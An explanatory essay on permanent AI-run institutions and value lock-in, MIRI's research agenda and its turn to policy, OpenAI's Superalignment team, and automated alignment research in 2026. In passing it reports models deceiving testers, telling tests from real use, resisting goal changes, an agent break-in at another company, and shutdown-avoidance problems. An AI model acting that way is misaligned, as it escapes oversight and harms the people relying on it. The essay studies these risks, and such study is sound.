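An institution run by AI could also watch everyone else. In 2022, chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, assigning one AI system to watch one person around the clock would cost $87,600 a year, several times the world's average income. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade. Even at the slowest rate, the annual cost would fall to about $2,400 in twenty years. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that an institution would need to watch people this closely. It might only have to stop them from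 building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or escaping into space.

Natural disasters would be less of a problem. Finnveden and colleagues use an estimate of about 1 in 10,000 per century for the risk of extinction or permanent collapse from natural causes. Large asteroids and volcanoes threaten people mainly by blocking sunlight and killing crops, and AI systems with nuclear power would not need crops. Finnveden and colleagues say they are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a hack might do far more damage in a highly centralised world.

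All of this assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had challenged this assumption in an earlier version of the idea. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had suggested that a government of digital people could stay in power for billions of years by resetting their virtual world whenever its rule came under threat. In *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?*, Hanson (2021) replied that digital people would do most of the economy's work. Resetting them would erase the skills they needed for their current jobs, and spying on them would cost money. A society that did these things would lose ground to societies that didn't.

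How much this matters depends on how much control slows growth. Suppose an open society grows by 5% a year while a tightly controlled rival grows by 4%. If they start out equal, the open one is 2.6 times as large after a century and about 120 times as large after five centuries. But if control reduces growth only from 5% to 4.99%, the open society is only about 5% larger after five centuries.

Karnofsky made a similar point to Hanson, arguing that a society might be able to fix some of its features in place without becoming much less competitive. Modern regimes have differed greatly in their ideology and respect for human rights and still competed with one another. Hanson had allowed for two exceptions, a world government and a situation in which defence is much easier than attack. In reply, Hanson said that anyone who thinks permanent lock-in is likely should explain why one of these is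 likely.

Later that year, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky described lock-in as one of the less developed parts of his case that this century could be the most important in history. He thought technology could greatly reduce most sources of change, including ageing, natural disasters and governments' limited control over events, and that competition between societies was the source most likely to remain. He called lock-in a serious possibility but said he was "far from confident" in his reasoning, and that most of his larger argument would hold without it.

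Continued competition could keep people from choosing their future. Karnofsky thought it might fill the galaxy with beings that do little except fight for resources. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, warns that competition could take the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen, much as it drove the spread of agriculture. He thinks a world government, strong coordination between states or a strong advantage for defenders could each prevent this in principle. But these conditions would also make lock-in easier, so creating them to limit the effects of competition could let one group decide the future.

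### From possible to likely

William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that lasting effects are likely, not just possible. Besides AI-run institutions, he describes three ways people could gain more control over the future. Leaders could live indefinitely. They could design new beings that share their values, in which case a dictator might not need to watch the population, because every citizen would approve of the regime. People could also alter their own minds, for example to make their religious faith unshakeable.

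Some of these mechanisms are weaker than they sound. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that dictators would stay in power only about four years longer on average if nobody aged. Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) points out that cities and firms can outlive their founders and still change their values a great deal. A long life helps preserve values only if something else keeps them from changing.

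MacAskill also expects fewer outside disruptions. Technological upheavals would end once people had invented everything worth inventing. One country could become dominant if AI improved so quickly that a small lead became decisive. Otherwise, rivals could sign a treaty and have AI systems enforce it, if each could verify what the other's systems were built to do. Space may also favour defenders, so whoever settled a star system first might keep it. These are some reasons to expect Hanson's exceptions, though MacAskill acknowledges that past advantages for defenders, such as castles, were temporary.

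A group wouldn't need permanent control from the outset. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure itself for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, and then another 40, a process he calls reaching "lock-in escape velocity". If the government has a 10% chance of losing power at each stage, it has only a 35% chance of getting through ten stages, which would take 10,230 years, and it will almost certainly fall eventually. But if the chance of losing power halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, it has about an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely. The government therefore has to improve its security faster than new dangers appear.

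The chance of lock-in may also add up over time. If a changeable world has a small chance each year of settling permanently, and that chance never falls towards zero, the world will eventually settle. At 0.1% a year, the chance that it settles is 63% within 1,000 years and more than 99% within 5,000. Even so, it may not settle soon, and people may not be able to predict which features will last.

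MacAskill thinks people would try to entrench themselves because they have so often tried before. One of his examples is the Albigensian Crusade of 1209 to 1229, which killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of a Christian sect that had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Another is Mary I of England, who burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. But her successor, Elizabeth I, outlawed the Mass within a few years, so Mary's case is good evidence that rulers want lock-in but gives little reason to think they can achieve it. MacAskill would say that AI could remove the obstacles of a ruler's death and a successor who disagrees, but that would require giving AI systems reliable goals, which is still an unsolved problem.

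He does not claim to be confident. In *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a short summary of the essay, he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion begins within ten years at over one in three. He expects the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Even on his estimate, about two-thirds of the variance would remain in 2100.

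### Fixing a mistake in place

If early choices could last for millions of years, people have a strong reason to influence them. They also have a strong reason not to choose too soon, because the methods that protect a good constitution would protect a bad one equally well.

MacAskill compares reloading the original AI system to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Madison was a slaveholder, and the Constitution he helped write prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves, and anyone from amending that clause, until 1808. Because the protection expired, Congress was able to ban the trade from that year. If the founders had made the protection permanent and left incorruptible judges to enforce it, later Americans could not have corrected it, however much their views changed.

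MacAskill writes in his 2022 book, as quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), that if lock-in is coming anyway, people should push for open-minded values, but that removing the risk altogether would be better. As a compromise, Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists all changes except a few kinds that its founders endorse, such as those that come from democratic votes or further moral reflection. The founders would commit to a way of making decisions and leave most of the decisions to others.

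Somebody would still have to enforce that arrangement. MacAskill acknowledges a "lock-in paradox", in which people must lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson thinks MacAskill underestimates the danger, because a central power strong enough to hold back competition while humanity reflects would also be strong enough to impose its own values. Hanson expects such powers to make values converge much faster than competition would.

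Whether it is better to commit now or wait depends partly on the risk that someone else will seize control in the meantime and lock in something bad. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people who fix a constitution now have a 70% chance of choosing a good one, and people who wait a century have a 95% chance. If the risk of a seizure is 2% per decade, those who wait have an 82% chance of getting through the century and a 78% chance of a good outcome overall, so waiting is better. If the risk is 5% per decade, the chance of a good outcome falls to 57%, and committing now is better. The two options are equally good when the risk is about 3% per decade.

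Nobody can estimate these numbers well, but the example shows that a higher chance of lock-in does not by itself strengthen the case for commitment. That case also depends on how much people would learn by waiting and whether they could prevent someone else from acting first. Measures that reduce the risk of a takeover make waiting safer, and people can support them without agreeing on what a good constitution would contain.

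### Who controls the AI that people use now

Today's AI companies are far less powerful than Finnveden's institution, but some critics already worry about who writes the rules. In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, an essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Stanger (2026) complains that the same companies train the leading models, own the infrastructure and can change the terms of use whenever they like. Customers can't transfer their history with one company's model to a competitor. She expects the customers' grandchildren to live under whatever system the companies build in the next few years.

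The essay offers little evidence that the system will last so long. It describes ordinary path dependence from switching costs, and a rival good enough to be worth the trouble could still win customers over. Stanger herself reports that new laptops will be able to run a model with 120 billion parameters without using a company's data centre. But she objects that running a model on their own machine doesn't give people control if the software maker can still change the permissions.

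Her best example of the problem is Facebook's Oversight Board, which the company set up in 2020 to review its content decisions and funded with more than $200 million. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg dropped fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting the board. Although the rules were easy to change, the company kept the power to change them.

Stanger proposes an alternative run by public libraries and other civic groups. It would restrict dangerous capabilities to people who prove their identity, keep users' activity private, divide control among local organisations and let users take their data elsewhere. She estimates that the first 100 to 150 organisations would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years, and the full system $50 billion to $75 billion over five years.

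Each of Stanger's local AI systems would also have an expiry date. A county historical society, for example, might run one under a three-year charter, and it would shut down unless the society's board voted to renew it. Finnveden's institution, by contrast, continues until something stops it. An expiry date helps people who have to build something before they know enough to choose well, although boards might come to renew the charters out of habit.

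Stanger wants people to choose an architecture early, before companies choose it for them, but one of her examples suggests why the choice should be easy to revise. In 2024 Taiwan's government asked 447 citizens to consider how online platforms should deal with deepfake scams. Many at first wanted to force platforms to disclose how their algorithms worked, but support fell by 27.5 percentage points after they discussed the drawbacks.

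## Research begun before the systems existed

People can start research long before they know enough to choose a design. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works, started unusually early. In 2014, three years before the transformer and eight years before ChatGPT, it published a mathematical research agenda for making superhuman AI safe. By 2024 it had decided that persuading governments to halt AI development mattered more than research.

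### A theory before the machine

In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) accepted that nobody could align a superhuman system before knowing what one looked like. But they thought researchers could already work out what problem such a system should solve.

Soares and Fallenstein compared this research to computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly in principle, by tracing every possible continuation to its end and working backwards. No computer can do that for a whole game, but programmers who know the ideal method can judge whether a shortcut comes close to it. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar ideal for general intelligence before anyone built the machine.

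They chose six topics:

- World models: how a system should learn about a world that contains the system itself.
- Decision theory: how a system should work out what would happen if it acted differently. If a program plays a game against an exact copy of itself, both will make the same move, but standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed.
- Logical uncertainty: how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has proved or disproved.
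- Vingean reflection: how a system can trust a successor smarter than itself, whose actions it can't work out in advance.
- Corrigibility: how to design a system that lets people correct it. One test problem is to find preferences that make a system shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to cause or prevent the press.
- Value learning: how a system can learn what people want. A system trained on examples of happy people might conclude that people value human-shaped objects that imitate happiness.

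Soares and Fallenstein left out problems that other researchers were likely to solve anyway, and looked for ones that people couldn't safely hand over to AI. For example, people shouldn't trust a system that has reasons to deceive its makers to design one that doesn't. Soares and Fallenstein admitted that the work might prove irrelevant, but thought it wiser to start early than to attempt all the theory at the last minute.

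In a LessWrong forum discussion of *MIRI's technical research agenda*, one reader doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before the systems existed, and expected safety and capability to develop together. Another pointed out that the builders of bridges and aircraft had needed experiments as well as theory. Soares agreed that a prototype would be immensely valuable, but none existed, and he thought it imprudent to wait for one. He also expected general intelligence to require more than deeper neural networks, and doubted that practical work on the systems of 2014 would be relevant later.

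### Putting a price on unproved claims

MIRI's best-known result concerns logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory can handle doubt about how a coin landed, but not doubt about a fact that follows from what a person already knows. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from the rules of arithmetic. In probability theory, a claim can never be less likely than something that implies it, so a perfect reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. But a person who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly put the chance that it is a 7 at 10%.

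In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues treated a reasoner's beliefs as market prices. Each mathematical claim has a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 50 cents on day *n* means that the reasoner then considers the claim 50% likely. A slow process, such as mathematicians publishing checked proofs, reveals which claims are true.

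The traders in this market are computer programs that place orders based on past prices. Each trader's running time on day *n* can grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no such trader can exploit its prices.

Suppose a program prints a single number, and shares in "it prints 3" and "it prints 4" each sell for 60 cents. A trader can sell one of each for $1.20. At most one of the claims is true, so the trader pays out at most $1 and keeps at least 20 cents, without running the program. The definition allows occasional mistakes like this, but if the market made them for an endless series of programs, the trader's profit would have no limit. A logical inductor therefore has to learn that such claims can't both be true, often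 long before it could run the programs.

The same reasoning applies to the digits of π. Suppose the market always charges 30 cents for "the *n*th digit is a 7". About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader that sells these shares receives 30 cents for each and pays out an average of 10 cents. After 1,000 digits it has made about $200, and it can limit its risk by waiting to learn each digit before betting on the next. If the price were 5 cents, a trader could profit by buying. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents, unless some fast program can predict the digits better than chance.

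Claims about the market itself are harder. One example is a claim that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Traders should buy it at 49 cents, because it is then true, and sell it at 50 cents, because it is then false. If they switched abruptly from buying to selling, no price would be stable. Garrabrant and colleagues require each trader's orders to change smoothly with prices, which guarantees that a trader who switches from buying to selling does neither at some price in between. A logical inductor's prices for a series of such claims end up extremely close to 50 cents.

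Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that a logical inductor exists by giving an algorithm for one. It combines the traders into a single firm, designed so that if any one of them could exploit the market, the firm could too. On day *n*, the algorithm finds prices at which the firm's trades can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true. This limits the firm's gains to 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second and so on, so they never total more than $1.

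A logical inductor also learns to trust its own future beliefs more than its present ones. This is relevant to Vingean reflection, because a system that improves itself has to rely on later reasoning that it can't check yet. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the result, suggested another use in learning people's goals. If a person makes a losing move in chess, an AI system shouldn't conclude that they wanted to lose. It needs a model of someone who knows the rules but hasn't worked out all their consequences.

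The paper attracted attention outside MIRI, including from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who told his blog's readers in *Stuff That's Happened* that it addressed a question they had repeatedly raised. But Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power, can take an extremely long time to reach good probabilities, and doesn't make decisions. It gives researchers a standard for good reasoning about mathematics, much as Shannon's method gives them one for playing chess, but nobody knows how to turn it into a safe AI system.

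### From mathematics to policy

In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to a new, largely private programme that involved much more engineering. Part of it was a search for practical foundations for AI that did not depend on gradient descent, which trains neural networks by repeatedly making small changes to their weights. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that this project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope left to keep it as their main work, and he was unsure why it had failed.

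His verdict was not about the 2014 agenda, which MIRI came to call *Agent Foundations*. A small team continued that work, and MIRI did not try to expand the team.

MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans, then changed course in 2023. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in its early 2024 strategy update that researchers were very unlikely to learn how to align superhuman AI in time to prevent human extinction. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been more capable than some staff expected, which suggested that dangerous systems might need few further advances. Policymakers and the public had also taken the risk more seriously than MIRI expected. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards superhuman AI until people understood it far better. If governments weren't ready for that, they could at least build the legal and technical means to stop later. Barnett's argument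 for preserving the option of restraint belongs to this later phase.

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) makes clear that an international agreement was hopeful only relative to the alternatives. One staff member dissented in a note to the strategy update, arguing that research was still MIRI's greatest advantage in the longer run and that MIRI should do more technical work on safety standards.

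The change came mainly because MIRI no longer expected the theory to be ready in time unless governments slowed AI development. It did not conclude that theory was useless. Soares and Fallenstein had thought their research would be useful whether superhuman AI came in ten years or a hundred. In late 2023, most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll on when general AI would arrive, and their median answer was nine years.

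### When work on a distant risk is worth most

Also in 2014, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord wrote an essay for the Global Priorities Project on how the value of work on a distant risk depends on when people do it. He described one effect that favours late work and four that favour early work.

Nearsightedness is a reason to wait, because the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends ten years on a particular approach to AI safety may find that it addressed the wrong problem, that others would have solved the problem anyway, or that later tools would have made the work much easier.

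Course setting is more valuable when done early, because a wrong direction does more harm the longer people follow it. MIRI, for example, was founded in 2000 to build superhuman AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. Continuing in the original direction for another twenty years would have been a much worse mistake than choosing an impractical research topic.

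Self-improvement means building lasting abilities, for instance through training or better management. People who build these abilities early can use them for longer. Growth means using today's work to get more work later, by investing money or recruiting people. Ord thought an hour spent building a movement early could produce a hundred hours of work later. But he warned that growing too fast might change a movement's values or make it collapse.

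Ord was least sure about the effect of serial depth, which is the need to do some work in stages, as when builders finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. Deep research may be similar, in which case it has to begin well before people need the results. But the examples he knew from business covered a couple of years at most, and he couldn't say how much earlier research on AI would have to start.

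Weighing these effects, Ord recommended that people spend the following decade mostly on setting a course, improving their abilities and growing, and leave most research on specific risks until later. He thought specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. He offered these figures as illustrations of what he found plausible, and they depended on having plenty of time. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040.

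Ord made exceptions for early research that would show whether a risk was real, earn academic respect or attract recruits. MIRI's agenda could also be judged on these grounds. Its theorems may have been premature, but the institute also wanted to get the young field of AI alignment off to a good start, and a list of well-defined problems gave newcomers something to work on.

### Ten steps in eight years

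Serial time is the calendar time that research needs because each step depends on the one before. Suppose a method of controlling AI requires ten such steps and each takes a year. A hundred teams would need ten years, the same as one team, because they can only work on one step at a time. If people will need the method in eight years, starting now is too late, however much money they spend.

Real projects usually combine dependent and independent work. If a project contains *W* team-years of work, its longest chain of dependent steps takes *C* years and there are *n* teams, it takes at least as long as the larger of

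*C* and *W* / *n*.

Suppose a research project takes 30 team-years of work, including a ten-year series of steps that must be done in order. One team needs 30 years, two need at least 15, and three need at least ten. Adding a fourth team can't reduce the ten-year minimum.

In their 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein thought a theory of logical uncertainty was necessary before anyone could properly describe a system that learns about a world containing itself, or explain what would happen if that system chose differently. Logical induction made progress on this first step. Garrabrant developed it while trying to combine two kinds of good reasoning that researchers had achieved only separately, a problem MIRI had described about six months earlier. Six months is quick for one step, but nobody knows how many more there are.

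AI systems could shorten the chain by doing some of the steps themselves. Suppose that in five years they can do six of the ten steps ten times as fast as people, that three of the six are in the second half of the chain, and that the other four still take a year each. People who start now will have finished five steps by then and will need 2.3 more years. People who wait until then to start will need 4.6 years.

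| When work begins | AI speeds up six steps | AI speeds up all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 7.3 years from now | 5.5 years from now |
| When the AI systems arrive | 9.6 years from now | 6 years from now |

If AI systems speed up only six steps, starting now lets the research meet the eight-year deadline it would otherwise miss. If they speed up every step, five years of early work bring the result forward by only six months. The case for starting early therefore depends on how much of the research AI systems can't speed up.

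Research steps that require people to trust an AI system may be the hardest to speed up. A system might take only an hour to propose a way to make its successor correctable, but people might need months to find out whether the proposal worked if they couldn't rely on the system's account. Soares and Fallenstein added that people need to understand a task before they can delegate it safely. Laboratories that expect AI to do much of their alignment research are betting that neither problem will delay them for long.

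### Hanson's case for waiting

Robin Hanson, who doubted that AI would make permanent institutions likely, also doubts that people should work on AI risk far in advance. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (September 2019), he accepted that AI would eventually deserve much attention. He thought 2019 was the wrong time because people would know more later and resources had other uses in the meantime. Money can also grow while people wait. At 5% a year, $1 million becomes about $1.6 million in ten years.

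Hanson expected problems to become apparent before it was too late to deal with them, and thought people usually anticipate problems well only when they have a concrete design to examine. When his interviewers suggested building a field of researchers in advance, he asked them to imagine people in the year 1000 founding a field to study nuclear war or social media addiction. He thought a field was worth building only shortly before people needed it.

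Hanson allowed an exception if a single AI system might suddenly become powerful enough to overwhelm everyone else, as Yudkowsky feared. In that case, people would have to act beforehand, without knowing when it would happen. Hanson considered such a sudden jump unlikely because innovation usually consists of many small advances. He noted that even the record for the best locomotive improved fairly smoothly from the early 1800s.

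A calculation shows why this matters to him. Suppose AI will take 200 years on average. If it depends on one breakthrough that is equally likely every year, the chance that it comes within ten years is about 5%, which is high enough to worry about. If it takes 100 small advances, each needing two years on average and varying independently, the total will usually be between about 180 and 220 years, and the chance that AI comes within ten years is practically zero.

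But this reassurance depends on the 200 years as well as the small steps. If each advance took two months on average, the same process would finish in about 17 years. Gradual progress makes the arrival of AI easier to predict for someone who knows the pace, but the pace can still be fast. Hanson expected slow progress for a separate reason. He had asked experienced researchers how far their own fields had come, and from their answers he estimated that human-level AI was at least a century away.

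He returned to the subject in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022). He expected many competing suppliers to sell AI systems of similar ability, which would improve no faster than customers could use them. A taxi firm would notice and replace a scheduling system that stopped sending cars to passengers. An AI system that ran a whole company or army could do more damage before anyone stopped it, but people already have ways to deal with managers and generals who seize control. Liability insurance could compensate bystanders who were harmed.

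A reader replying in *Linkpost* (2022) complained that Hanson had offered his own argument for safety without engaging with the arguments for risk. The complaint is partly fair. Hanson did discuss Yudkowsky's scenario of a sudden takeover, but he said little about systems that deceive their testers, and such deception could keep a firm from noticing a problem in time.

Another difficulty for his argument is that some research must be done in sequence. Saved money can pay for more researchers later, but they can't finish ten years of sequential work in eight. Ord's effects also weaken the comparison with the year 1000, since people can recruit and train researchers without knowing exactly what those researchers will study.

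### How his expectations have fared

As of late 2026, events have supported Hanson on the shape of progress more than on its speed. No single system has suddenly overtaken the others, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several Chinese developers compete with models of broadly comparable ability. METR's time horizon has followed a fairly steady curve, without one sudden jump. But it now doubles every few months, which makes an estimate of a century or more much harder to defend as a reason for waiting, even though the trend is measured mostly on tasks with checkable answers.

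Hanson also expected intelligence to come from many specialised tools, and AI firms to distinguish themselves by the tasks their systems do. Instead, the leading companies sell general-purpose models that write software, solve mathematical problems and, in some circumstances, break into computers.

Warning signs have appeared, as Hanson predicted. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, everyone could see a concrete failure while there was still time to respond. But the victim was another company, which counts against his view that one firm losing control of its AI poses little threat to others. He could reply that liability would cover the damage. That may be true of a break-in on this scale, but compensation would be little help after a disaster that also destroyed the insurer.

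His confidence that warnings will come early enough depends on people being able to see them. The second *International AI Safety Report* found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Visible incidents in 2026 therefore don't guarantee that people will see warnings from more capable systems.

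Hanson's argument seems strongest on the value of concrete designs. Nobody could have calculated the opaque serial depth of a transformer in 2014, and none of MIRI's six topics involved reading a model's written reasoning, which developers now treat as a practical safeguard. But he thought in 2019 that it was too soon to build a field, and within seven years companies urgently needed people who knew how to monitor and test AI agents, so even by his own rule it was time to build one.

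### Too early, too narrow or too hard

Starting early seems to have hurt the 2014 agenda, as Ord's argument about nearsightedness predicts. Soares and Fallenstein tried to protect themselves by choosing questions abstract enough to matter for any design. This kept their results from going out of date but also left the work far from any system people were building. Soares's doubts about neural networks encouraged the same distance. Yet he and Fallenstein had also warned that developers might reach superhuman AI with methods that work for reasons nobody fully understands. That description fits how people build today's models, whether or not those models lead to superhuman AI.

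The agenda was better at identifying problems than at solving them. It warned that an AI system might resist changes to its goals or deceive the people trying to correct it. Researchers have since observed models acting to preserve their preferences during training. In a personal comment on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, one MIRI employee called the agent foundations work a "slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. An employee has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible for a term like corrigibility, which researchers outside MIRI also use.

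Starting early can't be the whole explanation. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught simulated robots by asking people which of two short video clips showed better behaviour. OpenAI later used a version of this method to train ChatGPT. This safety research also began years before the systems that needed it, but it carried over because it used neural networks. In MIRI's 2017 programme, researchers deliberately looked for an alternative to the method that trains those networks. The programme was more practical than the 2014 agenda but still failed. The comparison suggests that the choice of approach mattered more than the starting date.

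MIRI would dispute what counts as success. In its 2024 update, it said that most alignment research, including its own, had avoided the central difficulties. Training a chatbot to be helpful may teach people little about how to control a system much smarter than they are. If MIRI is right, its agenda made little progress because the problem is extremely hard, and the more popular research looks successful only because nobody has yet tested it on such systems.

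A reader of that update offered another explanation, that too few people had tried. The reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach to the problem, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Physicists in the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether, a substance they believed carried light, partly because almost all of them took absolute rest for granted. If something similar happened in alignment, slow progress is stronger evidence that those assumptions are flawed than that the problem is hard.

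MIRI's history alone can't settle which explanation is right. MIRI was early, small and committed to an unusual approach, so nobody can tell what a larger or more varied group would have achieved with the same head start. When the research disappointed MIRI's staff, they could move on to something else, and no other developer had to rebuild anything. If the whole field had committed in 2014 to the foundations MIRI hoped to find, it would have been waiting for a design that never arrived.

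## Two laboratory deadlines for 2027

MIRI stopped expecting its theory to be ready in time, but two leading AI companies, which had far more money and could study working models, set themselves deadlines. In July 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to learn how to align superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than any person. In April 2025 Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed, by 2027, to detect most of a model's problems by examining its internal workings. Both companies accepted something like the fourth premise, that control would not keep up without a special effort, and each favoured one direction of research.

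### OpenAI's four-year plan

Developers align chatbots largely by having people rate their answers. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever wrote that they had no replacement for this method, which would stop working once AI systems were much smarter than the people rating them. They thought superintelligence could arrive before the end of the decade. Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, and Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, would lead a new team that aimed to solve the main technical problems by July 2027.

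The team did not plan to find the whole solution itself. It wanted to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, run it on a vast scale, and use it to align more capable systems step by step. People would have to be able to trust the first automated researcher, so the team planned to:

- train it on tasks that people find hard to judge, with other AI systems helping to evaluate its work;
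- search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model;
- train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to find out whether these checks caught them.

OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet", but it expected other teams to contribute and the new team's priorities to change as it learned more. The plan also combined several methods. They all served the goal of building an automated researcher, so the variety would have helped less if that goal turned out to be a mistake.

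### A weak teacher and a strong student

The team's best-known experiment was about how people could supervise a system smarter than themselves. Nobody had such a system, so *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used a weak AI model in place of the people and a stronger model in place of the smarter system.

They first trained the weak model on a task using correct answers. The weak model then labelled new examples, making some mistakes, and they trained the strong model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the strong model on correct answers. Their measure of success was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

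(student − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak teacher).

Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model gets 90% right after training on correct answers. A student that learns from the weak teacher's labels and scores 75% has recovered half of the 30-point gap, while one that copied every mistake would score 60% and recover none of it.

Students usually did better than their teachers. In the most widely quoted result, a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, and GPT-4 ended up performing almost as well as GPT-3.5. This required changing the training to encourage the student to keep its confident answers when the teacher disagreed. The student already knew a lot from pretraining, so the teacher's labels mainly had to show it which task to do. The method worked less well for predicting which chatbot answers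 people prefer, a task closer to what alignment requires.

Burns and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison with people was imperfect. A superhuman system trained on human writing might predict human mistakes very well, and could learn to repeat them. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a theoretical paper from 2025, similarly concludes that too much training makes the student fit the teacher's errors. It attributes the main limits on the student to the quality of the teacher and the goal set in training. The experiment was a reasonable result for a team five months old, but it was far from a method for supervising superintelligence.

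### How the team ended

OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to use over four years. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that six people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to that. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. The company did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

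The promise was also vague. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. The first reading would have given the team four times as much computing power as the second. A fixed amount of computing power also becomes a smaller share of the total as a company grows. If OpenAI's computing power had doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 total would have been only 2.5% of the 2026 total.

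In November 2023 Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman soon returned, but Sutskever never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage of computing power then got worse, and sources said the team had lost the only person with enough influence to argue for its budget. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. In May 2024, ten months into the four-year programme, Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining 25 or so members.

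Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked him and agreed that safety work had to improve as the stakes rose. They wanted to focus more on testing the models OpenAI was developing and less on theoretical approaches to future ones. That is a defensible approach to safety research, but in the public statements Kahn reports, neither side claimed that the idea of an automated alignment researcher had failed.

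The deadline may have helped OpenAI recruit people and justify such a large promise. But it gave the team little protection within the company, because OpenAI reviewed its computing budget every quarter, and research due in 2027 had to compete for computing power with products due much sooner.

### Automated researchers in 2026

Work on the idea continued after the team ended. Fortune (2024) reported that Jan Hendrik Kirchner, one of the researchers behind the weak-to-strong experiment, had left OpenAI by August 2024. Two years later, at Anthropic, he helped test automated alignment research directly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to correct ten faults in small models: sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs), jailbreaks, obeying instructions hidden in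 documents, power-seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, exploiting loopholes in a task, and concealing uncertainty.

Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote down how it was meant to work, and then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. It saw its score and tried again. The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap the method closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, so a very low score on any one of them sharply reduced the overall score. With two benchmarks, for instance, an agent that closed 81% of one gap and 1% of the other would get 9%, compared with 41% under an ordinary average.

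For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's results on another benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced nearly all the faults in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues warn that this is not a direct comparison, because the people could not test and improve their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it probably includes some luck. Chen and colleagues see the results as support for having people choose what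 to measure, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

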